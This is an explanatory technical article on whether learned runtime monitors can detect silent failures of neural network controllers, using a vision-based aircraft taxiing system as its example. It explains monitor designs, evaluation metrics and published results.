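# Can a learned monitor reliably detect that a neural network controller has silently failed?

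## What does it mean for a neural network controller to fail silently?

A neural network controller is a program that steers a physical system, such as a car, a drone or a robot arm, and that engineers train on examples instead of writing line by line. Engineers use these controllers mostly when the input is a camera image, because nobody knows how to write ordinary code that describes what a road or a pedestrian looks like. But the network can be badly wrong while its output looks normal. Designers therefore often add a monitor, a second component that runs alongside the controller and continually estimates whether the controller's output can be trusted. Many monitors are also trained with machine learning, and it is far from obvious that one learned component can reliably check another.

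### The control loop of a taxiing aircraft

The running example is a small aircraft that steers itself along the painted centreline of a taxiway. The example is based on TaxiNet, an experimental system that Boeing developed for DARPA, the US defence research agency. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested TaxiNet in a flight simulator in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). They and later groups used simulated runways instead of taxiways, but the task is the same. Numbers that don't come from an experiment are labelled "illustrative".

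A camera on the right wing takes a picture of the pavement ahead. A neural network turns the picture into two estimates: the cross-track error, which is the sideways distance between the aircraft and the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's nose and the line. In the version that *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes, the picture measures 360 by 200 pixels and the network has about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. A short handwritten formula then converts the estimates into a steering command. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, give it as

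$$u = \tan(-0.74\,\hat{p}_x - 0.44\,\hat{\theta})$$

where $u$ is the rate of turn, $\hat{p}_x$ the estimated cross-track error and $\hat{\theta}$ the estimated heading error. The aircraft turns, the camera takes its next picture from a slightly different place, and the loop starts again. The network and the formula together make up the controller.

The formula doesn't use the aircraft's true position. If the aircraft is four metres to the right of the line and the network outputs 0.1 metres (illustrative figures), the formula commands almost no correction, and the aircraft keeps rolling towards the edge. The accident to avoid is running off the side of the pavement. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) lists two of the many possible causes: a controller malfunction that steers the aircraft away from the line, and centreline markings hidden by dirt, weather or darkness.

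The supervisor around this loop consists of the monitor and logic that responds to the monitor's alarms by switching to a fallback, a simpler and safer behaviour such as braking to a stop. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a supervisor for the taxiing aircraft that has three commands: NORMAL, SLOW and HALT. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, which avoids some needless stops on the runway. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023) describes a gentler fallback, in which each suspicious image takes 0.01 metres per second off a taxiing speed of 5 metres per second. The system could process 25 images a second, so a full stop would take about twenty seconds of unbroken alarms.

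### Failures that produce no error signal

A silent failure is a wrong output or an unsafe course of action that produces no error signal. Most software faults leave some trace. A program that crashes stops sending commands, a camera with a loose cable returns an error code, and a computation that overruns its time limit trips a timer. When the network fails silently, it returns two wrong numbers in the usual range and at the usual time.

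This was common in the 2020 prototype. Fremont and colleagues simulated more than 4,000 thirty-second runs in varied daylight and weather, with the aircraft starting up to 8 metres from the centreline. The aircraft had to get within 1.5 metres of the centreline in under ten seconds and stay there. Only 55.2% of the runs met this requirement, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway. When the researchers repeated the failing runs using the true position instead of the network's estimates, all of them met the requirement, so the network was at fault, not the steering formula. Retraining on more varied images reduced the share of runs that left the runway to 0.6% in the best version, which still leaves failures for a monitor to detect.

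The definition covers both a wrong estimate and an unsafe course, which are different things. Gupta and colleagues found positions from which a small perception error sent the aircraft off the runway, and others where a larger error did no harm. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) uses the term more narrowly, calling a failure silent only if the prediction is wrong and the confidence check also passes it. In the terms used here, that is a silent failure that is also a miss, meaning that the monitor raises no alarm.

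Silent failures have at least four kinds of cause, and the most discussed is unfamiliar conditions. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the controller's training data. Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, deliberately produced such inputs by training the taxiing network only on morning images and then running it at four in the afternoon.

Networks also make ordinary mistakes on familiar input. The best classifier cited in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, is wrong on about 9% of test images that come from the same source as its training images. On the runway, Chakraborty and Bansal found a starting position from which the network's estimates followed a painted side strip instead of the centreline, taking the aircraft off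 the edge. The failure disappeared when the strip was covered with a runway-coloured patch, and also at night, when the strip was too dark for the network to detect. A random search needed 145 simulations on average to find the failure once. The training images came from the same simulator, but if none of them showed such a strip, the failure was partly due to unfamiliar conditions.

A hardware fault can corrupt the network itself. Suppose electrical noise flips one bit of a stored weight. If the weight is 0.5 in the usual 32-bit format and the flip hits the lowest bit of the exponent, the weight becomes 1.0. Any number is a valid weight, so the program keeps running with a slightly different network unless the memory has error-correcting codes. The camera image is still normal, so a monitor that looks only at images cannot detect the fault.

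Finally, someone may cause the failure deliberately. Ferreira and colleagues mention attackers who paint black lines on a road so that a car's network reads them as lane markings. Painting a false centreline on a taxiway would be the same kind of attack.

### Why monitors came to be learned

Safety monitors are older than neural networks, and traditionally they check written rules. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that must not hit people. Engineers turn this aim into a rule that compares the robot's braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle, and the robot stops when the obstacle is too close. More elaborate rules use temporal logic, a notation for describing how signals behave over time. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) explains that one widely used version is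 built from comparisons of a signal with a fixed value, with operators such as "always" and "eventually" to specify when each comparison must hold. Boeing's requirement is easy to write in this form, as "always, cross-track error is at most 1.5 metres".

A simulator can check that rule because it holds the aircraft's true position. On a real taxiway, if the network is the only source of position, the monitor can only compare the network's own estimate with 1.5 metres. It will miss a violation whenever the network wrongly places the aircraft within that limit. A rule that checks whether the network read the image correctly would need the correct reading, which is what the network was there to supply. Engineers can't write the rule in terms of pixels either, because the image consists of 216,000 numbers (360 × 200 pixels in three colours) and no one can list the combinations that show an aircraft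 two metres left of the line in light rain. They could write a rule that uses a separate sensor such as GPS, but the check would then depend entirely on that sensor.

Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021) explain in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* that failures are hard to detect during operation because there are no correct labels to compare the network's outputs with. Monitors therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as records of past failures, inconsistencies between outputs, or the network's own uncertainty. Gupta and colleagues' monitor uses the first kind of evidence, records of failures. They computed the positions from which the controller would eventually steer the aircraft off the runway, labelled 240,000 simulated images by whether they came from such positions, and trained a second network to predict the label.

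Whatever evidence a monitor uses, it usually produces a single number, which *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2019) calls the anomaly score. A higher score means a more suspicious case, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

### Four outcomes and three measures

The controller is either right or wrong, and the monitor either raises an alarm or doesn't, so there are four outcomes. The table shows them for an illustrative set of 1,000 cases in which the controller is wrong 50 times.

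| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Controller wrong (50) | Caught failure: 45 | Miss: 5 |
| Controller right (950) | False alarm: 38 | Correct pass: 912 |

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures to summarise such results. Their general form scores each situation $x$ twice, once for safety ($R^S$) and once for progress with the mission ($R^M$), and averages over the operational design domain $\mathcal{D}$, the written set of conditions under which the system is meant to work:

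$$SG = \int_{\mathcal{D}} p(x)\,\big(R^S_{(f,m)}(x) - R^S_f(x)\big)\,dx$$

$$RH = \int_{\mathcal{D}} p(x)\,\big(R^S_{f^*}(x) - R^S_{(f,m)}(x)\big)\,dx$$

$$AC = \int_{\mathcal{D}} p(x)\,\big(R^M_f(x) - R^M_{(f,m)}(x)\big)\,dx$$

Here $f$ is the controller alone, $(f,m)$ is the controller with its monitor, $f^*$ is an ideal controller that is always right, and $p(x)$ is the likelihood of meeting situation $x$. Safety gain (SG) is the hazard that the monitor removes, residual hazard (RH) is the hazard that remains, and availability cost (AC) is the useful work lost to alarms.

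When every output is either right or wrong and all errors count the same, the integrals reduce to fractions of the test cases. Safety gain is caught failures over all cases, 45/1,000 = 0.045. Residual hazard is missed failures over all cases, 5/1,000 = 0.005. Availability cost is false alarms over all cases, 38/1,000 = 0.038. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to 0.05, the error rate of the unmonitored controller. Residual hazard therefore depends on both the monitor's catch rate and how often the controller errs. This monitor catches 90% of failures. If it caught the same share for a controller that is wrong 200 times in 1,000, the residual hazard would be 0.02, four times as high.

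A monitor's measured performance also depends on whether we count perception errors or the accidents that follow. In one experiment by Guerin and colleagues, a simulated car had to brake for a pedestrian who stepped out between parked vehicles. The monitor did well when judged on perception errors, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. But it prevented only half of the accidents, and availability fell by 80% because in this set-up a single alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. Similarly, for the taxiing aircraft, the monitor of Gupta and colleagues caught about 92% of the dangerous images at one airport, but in a test there it only reduced the share of starting states that led off the runway from 25.75% to 18.24%. One likely reason is that the gentle fallback cannot rescue an aircraft already close to the edge.

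Each of these figures is calculated at a single threshold, but researchers often want to compare monitors before choosing a threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots, for every possible threshold, the share of failures the monitor catches against the share of correct outputs that trigger a false alarm. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen correct output. An AUROC of 0.5 corresponds to guessing, and 1 to perfect separation.

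### What "reliably" could mean

In most published results, "reliable" means a low average miss rate on some test set. Gupta and colleagues tested the monitor at a time of day and at two airports absent from the training data, and it caught between 90% and 97% of dangerous images. Its misses clustered near the boundary between safe and unsafe positions, where two almost identical images can have opposite outcomes, and on a runway with yellow lines, which the training images lacked. In the same year, Bungert and colleagues compared nine confidence scores on medical images and found that none reliably prevented silent failures.

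Results on robots since then are mixed. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) reports a monitor that predicted 91% of failures. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), one monitor reached an AUROC of 0.985 and caught 84% of failures. On a physical robot handling cups, the best monitor in that paper caught 8 of 14 failures with one false alarm. Its AUROC was 0.70, with an uncertainty range of 0.49 to 0.90, which includes chance performance (0.5).

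In a stricter sense, a reliable monitor has a bound, with stated confidence, on the share of failures it misses, for example "with 95% confidence, this monitor misses at most 5% of failures". The illustrative monitor above missed 5 of 50 failures, or 10%. If those 50 were independent draws from the conditions of use, we could say with 95% confidence only that it misses at most about 20%. Tightening the bound requires more recorded failures, which are expensive to collect on a real aircraft. Sentinel, a monitor for robots in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), has no such guarantee because calibrating it would require recordings of both successful and failed runs.

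In the strictest sense, reliable detection means missing no failures within a defined class. Suppose, for illustration, that the class is "the aircraft is more than 1.5 metres from the centreline" and that a GPS receiver is never off by more than 0.5 metres. A check that raises an alarm whenever the measured offset exceeds 1 metre then catches every such failure, whatever the network did and however strange the image was. It will also sometimes raise an alarm when the aircraft is only 0.6 metres off the line, and it cannot catch a wrong estimate that has not yet moved the aircraft.

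## What can a learned monitor measure?

A monitor doesn't have the correct answer to compare with, so it has to measure something else that tends to change when the controller goes wrong. On the taxiing aircraft, it can measure the camera image, the numbers inside the network as it processes the image, the network's two position estimates, and how the estimates and the aircraft's motion change over many images.

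### Signals in the camera image

The simplest monitors compute a few statistics of the whole image. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, 2026) built one for a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. The researchers fitted a curve to the distribution of each measurement over the training images and marked off the most extreme values, for example the outermost 1%. During operation, the monitor raises an alarm if any of the four measurements is that extreme.

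Such a monitor should detect fog, glare, darkness and some camera faults, but it reveals little about what the image shows. For example, a false centreline painted on the taxiway hardly changes the brightness of the whole image.

An autoencoder also responds to content. It is a network that squeezes an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. Engineers train it on images from normal operation, with no labels and no examples of failure, until the rebuilt images closely match the originals. The anomaly score is the mean squared difference between the two:

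$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of pixel values, $x_i$ is a value in the original image, and $\hat{x}_i$ is the corresponding value in the rebuilt image. The short list only has room for patterns that were common in training, so the autoencoder usually rebuilds an unfamiliar scene badly.

Averaging the squared error over all pixels is a weakness when the important object is small. Suppose, for illustration, that pixel values run from 0 to 1, the centreline covers 1% of the image, and dirt on the line makes the rebuilt image wrong by 0.5 there. This adds 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025 to the score. A slight change of light that makes every pixel wrong by 0.05 adds the same amount.

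Neither score uses any information from the controller. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, note that the only link between an autoencoder monitor and the driving network is that both were trained on the same images. A flipped bit in the taxiing network therefore leaves the score unchanged.

### Signals inside the network

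As a network processes an image, each layer turns its input into a new list of numbers, called activations. A monitor can compare these with the activations that the training images produced. The comparison needs no retraining: engineers run the training images through the finished network, record the activations $z$ at one layer, and compute their mean $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much each activation varies and which ones rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance then measures how far a new image lies from the mean, relative to the usual variation in that direction:

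$$s(x) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

For classifiers, engineers usually compute a separate mean for each class and measure the distance to the nearest mean. The taxiing network has no classes, so one mean is enough.

A toy case with two activations and four training images (all values illustrative) shows the calculation. Let the training images produce the points (2, 2), (8, 8), (4, 6) and (6, 4). Their mean is (5, 5). Averaging the squares and products of the deviations gives

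$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix} 5 & -4 \\ -4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

so an image that deviates from the mean by $a$ in the first activation and $b$ in the second has the squared score

$$s^2 = \frac{5a^2 - 8ab + 5b^2}{9}$$

Each of the four training images scores 1.41, so they all pass a threshold of 2. Consider two new images, at (7, 7) and (7, 3), both at an ordinary distance of 2.83 from the mean. The image at (7, 7) deviates by (2, 2), which gives $s^2 = 8/9$ and a score of 0.94, so it passes. The image at (7, 3) deviates by (2, −2), which gives $s^2 = 72/9 = 8$ and a score of 2.83, so the monitor raises an alarm. The second score is higher because the two activations mostly rose and fell together in the training images, but at (7, 3) one is high while the other is low.

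A box monitor is cruder and faster. It stores each activation's lowest and highest values in training and raises an alarm when a new value falls outside that range. In the toy case both activations ranged from 2 to 8, so the box accepts (7, 3), which the Mahalanobis distance rejected. It also rejects (8.5, 8.5), which has a Mahalanobis score of only 1.65. Engineers can reduce the empty space inside a box by sorting the training points into groups and drawing a smaller box around each group. Dario and colleagues do this with the activations just before the runway detector's output, using only activations from correct detections so that the boxes don't include the network's known mistakes.

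Real layers are much larger. With 384 activations, a covariance matrix has 73,920 distinct entries to estimate, while a single box has 768 limits. Either monitor should detect images that the network processes in an unusual way, even if the pixels look ordinary. It may also detect a damaged weight if the damage changes the activations at the monitored layer. But if the network turns a strange scene into ordinary activations at that layer, neither monitor can detect it there.

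### Signals in the output

A classifier produces one raw number, or logit, for each class. The softmax formula converts the logits $z_k$ into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the largest of these is the network's confidence. An anomaly score follows at once:

$$s(x) = 1 - \max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

This score costs almost nothing and should reveal images on which the network is torn between two classes. It depends only on the differences between logits, though. The energy score also uses their overall size:

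$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Suppose a two-class network produces logits of 10 and 5 for one image and 2 and −3 for another. The softmax confidence is 99.3% for both, but the energy is about −10 for the first image and −2 for the second. The energy score assumes that familiar images tend to produce large logits, so it treats the second image, which has the higher energy, as more suspicious.

Overconfidence makes both scores less reliable. Rahman and colleagues cite evidence that deep networks often make wrong predictions with high confidence on data unlike their training data, and they describe one remedy, ConfidNet. The correct class is known during training, so engineers can look up the probability the classifier gave it. They then train a second network to predict this probability from the image. When the classifier makes a confident mistake, its highest probability is large but its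 probability for the correct class is small, and the second network has learned to estimate the probability for the correct class.

The taxiing network outputs a distance and an angle instead of class logits, so neither softmax confidence nor energy applies to it directly. An ensemble does. Engineers train several copies of the network on the same data from different random starting weights, run all of them on each image, and use the variance of their answers as the score:

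$$s(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(f_n(x) - \bar{f}(x)\big)^2$$

where $f_n(x)$ is the answer of copy $n$ and $\bar{f}(x)$ the average. If five copies put the aircraft 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 metres from the line, the variance is 0.02. If they answer 0.1, 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9 metres, the average is still 2.0 and the aircraft steers exactly as before, but the variance is 1.84 (illustrative figures). Disagreement should reveal images for which the training data left the answer open, so that each copy filled the gap differently.

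Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble of networks with less computation, because only one network has to be trained. It runs that network several times on the same input, switching off a different random selection of units each time, and measures how much the answers vary.

### A comparison in simulated driving

In 2024, Grewal and colleagues compared these output scores with two older monitors, SelfOracle and ThirdEye. SelfOracle uses an autoencoder. ThirdEye computes its score from attention maps, which mark the parts of the image that influenced the steering. The simulated car steered with DAVE-2, an NVIDIA network that turns camera images into steering commands. To compute the output scores, the researchers trained their own copies of DAVE-2 on more than 32,000 images of sunny driving.

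The test contained 265 failures in which the car left the track. Some happened in extreme weather or darkness and some in milder rain, fog or snow. The rest happened in sunshine, with driving networks that earlier researchers had deliberately made faulty. A monitor got credit for a failure if it raised an alarm in a given one-second window up to three seconds before the car left the track. The table averages the results over these windows.

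| Monitor | Caught, extreme weather | Caught, milder weather | Caught, faulty networks | Correct alarms, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 90% | 93% | 96% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% | 89% | 92% | 78% |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 96% | 83% | 95% | 37% |
| Autoencoder | 95% | 84% | 57% | 60% |
| Attention maps | 94% | 75% | 95% | 24% |

In bad weather, the autoencoder caught nearly as many failures as the ensembles. It caught far fewer than they did on the faulty networks, where the images showed normal weather. The ensemble of five was also faster, taking 2.5 milliseconds per image against 12.8 for the autoencoder.

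These figures probably overstate how well all the monitors perform, because the researchers report each one at its best threshold. In the result for faulty networks, the ensembles also seem to have scored images from drives on which a different network was steering, since the recorded drives came from earlier work and the ensembles were new. If so, their disagreement would reflect the car's unusual position on the road more than the faulty network itself.

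### Signals in behaviour over time

All the scores so far can work from a single image, but a sequence of images allows other checks. At 5 metres per second and 25 images a second, the taxiing aircraft moves 0.2 metres between images, so its true distance from the centreline can't change by more than that. If the estimate jumps by 2 metres, at least one of the two estimates is wrong. This check needs no training, but it can't detect a steady error like the one Chakraborty and Bansal found, where the aircraft smoothly followed a painted side strip. A second check, on whether the aircraft is getting where it should, would be more likely to detect that failure.

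*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) combines these two ideas in Sentinel, a monitor for robot arms and mobile robots. The controllers in the study learn from human demonstrations, which often contain several good ways to do the same thing, so each controller samples a plan of future actions at random from a learned distribution. It carries out the first few actions and then makes a new plan. If each plan covers 16 actions and the robot carries out 8 before planning again (illustrative figures), the second half of the old plan covers the same moments as the first half of the new one.

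Sentinel's first detector, called STAC, measures how far the two plans differ over this overlap. A single pair of plans could differ by chance, so STAC samples a whole batch of plans each time and compares the two distributions. It then adds up the differences since the start of the run:

$$\eta_t = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \hat{D}\big(\bar{\pi}_{ik},\, \tilde{\pi}_{(i+1)k}\big)$$

Here $k$ is the number of actions carried out between plans, $j$ the number of times the controller has replanned so far, $\bar{\pi}_{ik}$ the old distribution over the time steps that both plans cover, $\tilde{\pi}_{(i+1)k}$ the new one, and $\hat{D}$ a statistical distance between them. A high total should indicate erratic behaviour, such as a robot that keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. STAC needs no training, but engineers need recordings of successful runs to set its threshold.

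A robot that steadily puts an object in the wrong place gets a low STAC score. Sentinel's second detector covers this case with a vision-language model, a general-purpose AI model that accepts images and text. The model receives a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and it classifies the run as fine or failing. GPT-4o, one of the models used in 2024, took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is too slow to prevent a collision but often fast enough to detect that a robot is making no progress. Sentinel raises an alarm when either detector does.

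*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* describes a simulated task in which two robots had to close a box. The researchers changed the size of the box so that the controller succeeded in only 41% of runs. STAC caught 99% of the failures and wrongly stopped 7% of the successes. A monitor that compared the controller's internal features with those from earlier successful runs caught every failure but also stopped every success, because all the boxes were unfamiliar. In the paper's tests where most failures were of the calm kind, STAC alone caught 44% and the full Sentinel caught 93%.

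The language model needed the video. When GPT-4o received only one image in the box task, it classified every run as failing.

In the physical test, a mobile robot had to push a chair into place, and the researchers evaluated only 10 successful and 10 failed runs. STAC caught 8 of the failures, the language model caught 9, and the two together caught all 10, with one false alarm. With so few failures tested, the true catch rate of the combined monitor could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence.

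### Requiring two signals at once

Sentinel raises an alarm when either of its two detectors fires. FIPER, the monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, raises one only when two scores are high at the same time. The rationale is that a controller can often cope with an unfamiliar scene, and that brief uncertainty is normal even in a successful run.

The first score measures how unfamiliar the scene is. It uses two small networks that take the controller's internal features as input. One, $g$, has random weights that never change. Engineers train the other, $f_\theta$, to reproduce the outputs of $g$ on successful runs. On familiar scenes the two agree, and on unfamiliar ones they drift apart, so the distance between them can serve as a score:

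$$s_{\mathrm{RND}}(O_t) = \lVert f_\theta(O_t) - g(O_t) \rVert_2$$

where $O_t$ is the recent observation. The second score measures uncertainty in the planned actions. The monitor samples $B$ plans of $H$ actions each, and for every future moment it estimates the entropy $\hat{E}$ of the sampled actions by sorting them into bins:

$$s_{\mathrm{ACE}}(A_t) = \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \hat{E}\big(a^{(1)}_{t+i|t}, \dots, a^{(B)}_{t+i|t}\big)$$

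Entropy is better than variance for detecting that a controller has no clear plan. As an illustration, suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, and half the sampled actions steer at −1 and half at +1. The variance is 1, but the actions fill only two bins, so the entropy is 0.69. If the controller has no clear plan and its actions are spread evenly between −1 and +1 over ten bins, the variance falls to 0.33 while the entropy rises to 2.30. FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps so that one odd image doesn't trigger an alarm.

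The researchers tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two physical ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. They used 50 successful runs per simulated task and 10 per physical task for training and calibration. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs caught and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm. It was 0.78 for FIPER, 0.69 for the best of four earlier monitors and 0.68 for STAC. On failed runs, FIPER raised its alarm after an average of 30% of the maximum running time, compared with 42% for STAC.

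FIPER caught 91% of failures but also raised an alarm on 35% of successful runs. With a more cautious threshold, which has a guarantee on false alarms, it caught 72% of failures and flagged 16% of successes. Requiring only one of the two scores to be high, at the original threshold setting, caught every failure but flagged 95% of successes. Performance also depended heavily on the task, with balanced accuracy ranging from 0.66 for sorting blocks to 0.96 for the chair. The researchers chose the window length and type of threshold, for both FIPER and the methods it was compared with, based on results from these same five tasks, so performance would probably be worse on a new task.

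The FIPER experiments also raise the objection that a running total like STAC's mainly detects how long a run lasts. STAC adds up its score from the start of the run, so the total grows with time, and failed runs usually last longer because they continue to the time limit. FIPER reports that running totals worked much better on tasks where failures lasted much longer than successes. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block, STAC had a balanced accuracy above 90% in its developers' tests and 71% in the FIPER comparison, which used the same recorded runs. The two groups set their thresholds differently, so the gap isn't all due to the score. Still, the objection seems sound to the extent that a monitor is meant to give early warning.

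### ODD, OOD and OMS monitors

Dario and colleagues sort monitors by the kind of problem they should detect. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks the written conditions of use, usually with fixed rules and extra sensors. For the taxiing aircraft, this might mean checking that it is daytime and that the aircraft's speed is below a limit. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor looks for inputs unlike the training data, and in this scheme it can use only the input. An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor uses the network's activations or outputs to look for signs that this particular network is wrong, and researchers should judge it by whether the network was actually wrong. Mahalanobis distance, box monitors and energy scores count as OMS monitors here, although researchers usually present them as OOD detectors. This is because an odd activation may come from an odd image or from a fault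 in the network, and the score alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

The categories matter because the three monitors catch partly different errors, as Dario and colleagues found with their runway detector. Their ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach path, the OOD monitor used the four image statistics, and the OMS monitor used boxes. The detector was wrong on about 20% of the 2,212 test images.

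| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD: approach path | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| OOD: image statistics | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| OMS: boxes | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

Together they caught about half the errors and rejected 39% of the images the detector had got right. The researchers consider this availability too low for safety-critical use.

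The order changed on artificially degraded images. With light random noise, the image statistics caught every error, but only by rejecting practically every image, while the boxes caught 12% of the errors. With a medium frosted-glass blur, the image statistics and the boxes each caught only about 16%, so neither the input nor the activations gave much warning.

### Checking that the right features are present

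According to Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 guidance on machine learning lists three things to monitor during operation: the model's input, its output and its "situation representation". They take the last to mean the features the network computes between input and output. They mark several of the objectives behind this list as "anticipated", so part of the scheme was apparently still provisional in the 2024 guidance.

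They think the first two targets have established monitors, and they propose one for the third. It checks whether the features that the network needs are present, whereas most activation monitors check whether the features look unusual.

The researchers' network locates the four corners of a runway. It divides each picture into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 activations. Single activations rarely have a clear meaning, so the researchers used dictionary learning to find 512 recurring directions in the activations, called atoms. They then described each patch as a combination of at most eight atoms. Some atoms respond to runway edges or threshold markings, others to the colours or textures of a particular image source. To separate the two kinds, the researchers compared how often each atom appeared in pictures from two simulators and two sources of satellite images. They labelled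 the half whose frequency varied least "contentful" and the rest "stylistic". About 82% of the weight in the network's final step fell on contentful atoms.

The monitor itself is a short formula. For each picture it notes which atoms are present ($a_j = 1$) or absent ($a_j = 0$) and computes the probability that the network has what it needs:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{j=1}^{512} \beta_j a_j\Big)$$

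The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training forces $b$ to be zero or negative and every $\beta_j$ to be zero or positive, so an atom can only count toward trusting the network. It also sets most of the $\beta_j$ to exactly zero. In one version, 34 atoms remained, 78% of them contentful, and the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96. Unlike a Mahalanobis distance, the monitor shows an engineer which expected features were missing.

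The test was easy, however. The trustworthy pictures contained the runway, and the untrustworthy ones were cropped from the same images so that all four runway corners lay outside the frame. The score of 0.96 therefore measures how well the monitor detects that the runway is missing, not how often it would detect that the network had misplaced the corners of a visible runway.

Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the labels have a weakness too. If all four image sources mostly show clear skies, an atom that responds to clear sky will count as contentful. A second network, trained from scratch, put almost the same share of its weight on contentful atoms (80%) as the first, although its median error was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first. On the taxiway, a monitor of this kind should raise an alarm when dirt hides the centreline, but it would probably let the aircraft follow a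 painted side strip if the strip activates the same atoms as the centreline.

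## Are unusual inputs the ones the network gets wrong?

Several of these scores measure how much an input differs from the training data. They work as failure monitors only if the network is mostly right on usual inputs and mostly wrong on unusual ones. The table gives illustrative counts for 1,000 images from a taxiing aircraft whose network was trained on clear mornings, on runways that often had painted side strips. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) reports situations like these in simulation.

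| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Usual image (900) | Clear morning, centreline in full view: 882 | Clear morning, network follows a side strip: 18 |
| Unusual image (100) | Overcast sky, network still finds the centreline: 60 | Night, centreline too dark to make out: 40 |

The controller in those simulations worked in cloudy conditions because it averages neighbouring pixels before passing the image to the network, which removes most of the difference between sunny and overcast scenes. A monitor that scores the original image could still raise an alarm.

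Suppose engineers had a perfect OOD detector, which raises an alarm on every unusual image and on no usual one. It would catch 40 of the 58 errors (69%), and 60 of its 100 alarms would be false. It would miss all 18 errors on clear mornings, and no improvement in detecting unusual images could change that. In general, let $q$ be the share of images that are unusual, $e_u$ the network's error rate on unusual images and $e_f$ its error rate on familiar ones. The perfect OOD detector then catches a share

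$$C = \frac{q\,e_u}{q\,e_u + (1-q)\,e_f}$$

of all errors, and a share $e_u$ of its alarms are correct.

### Testing monitors on errors

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, made this case early. They argue that researchers should test a monitor on whether it detects out-of-model-scope (OMS) inputs, the ones on which the network is wrong. The scope of a network $f$ is the set of inputs it gets right:

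$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x \in \mathcal{X} \mid f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all possible inputs and $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer. The scope changes whenever engineers retrain the network. Whether an image is OOD depends only on the training data, so an OOD test uses the same labels for a good network as for a bad one.

The experiments used three standard collections of small images: CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, which show animals and everyday objects, and SVHN, which shows house numbers. They paired each collection with nine sets of unusual images. Three sets showed things outside the network's classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated pictures, and three contained pictures deliberately altered to fool the network. With two network designs, this gave 54 test cases.

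The researchers knew which images were unusual, so they could simulate a perfect OOD detector. Images of things outside the network's classes are the detector's most favourable case, because the network cannot be right on any of them ($e_u = 1$). Even on these images, the median share of errors caught was below 93%. The share was lower for the altered and attacked images, where many of the alarms were also false.

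The 93% figure depends on the mix of images, and in practice it would probably be much lower. One of the networks misclassified 6.3% of ordinary CIFAR10 images, or 630 in 10,000. If a test adds 10,000 images of unknown things, the perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of 10,630 errors, or 94%. If the test adds only 100, the detector catches 100 of 730, or 14%. An aircraft that spends nearly all its time on ordinary taxiways is closer to the second case.

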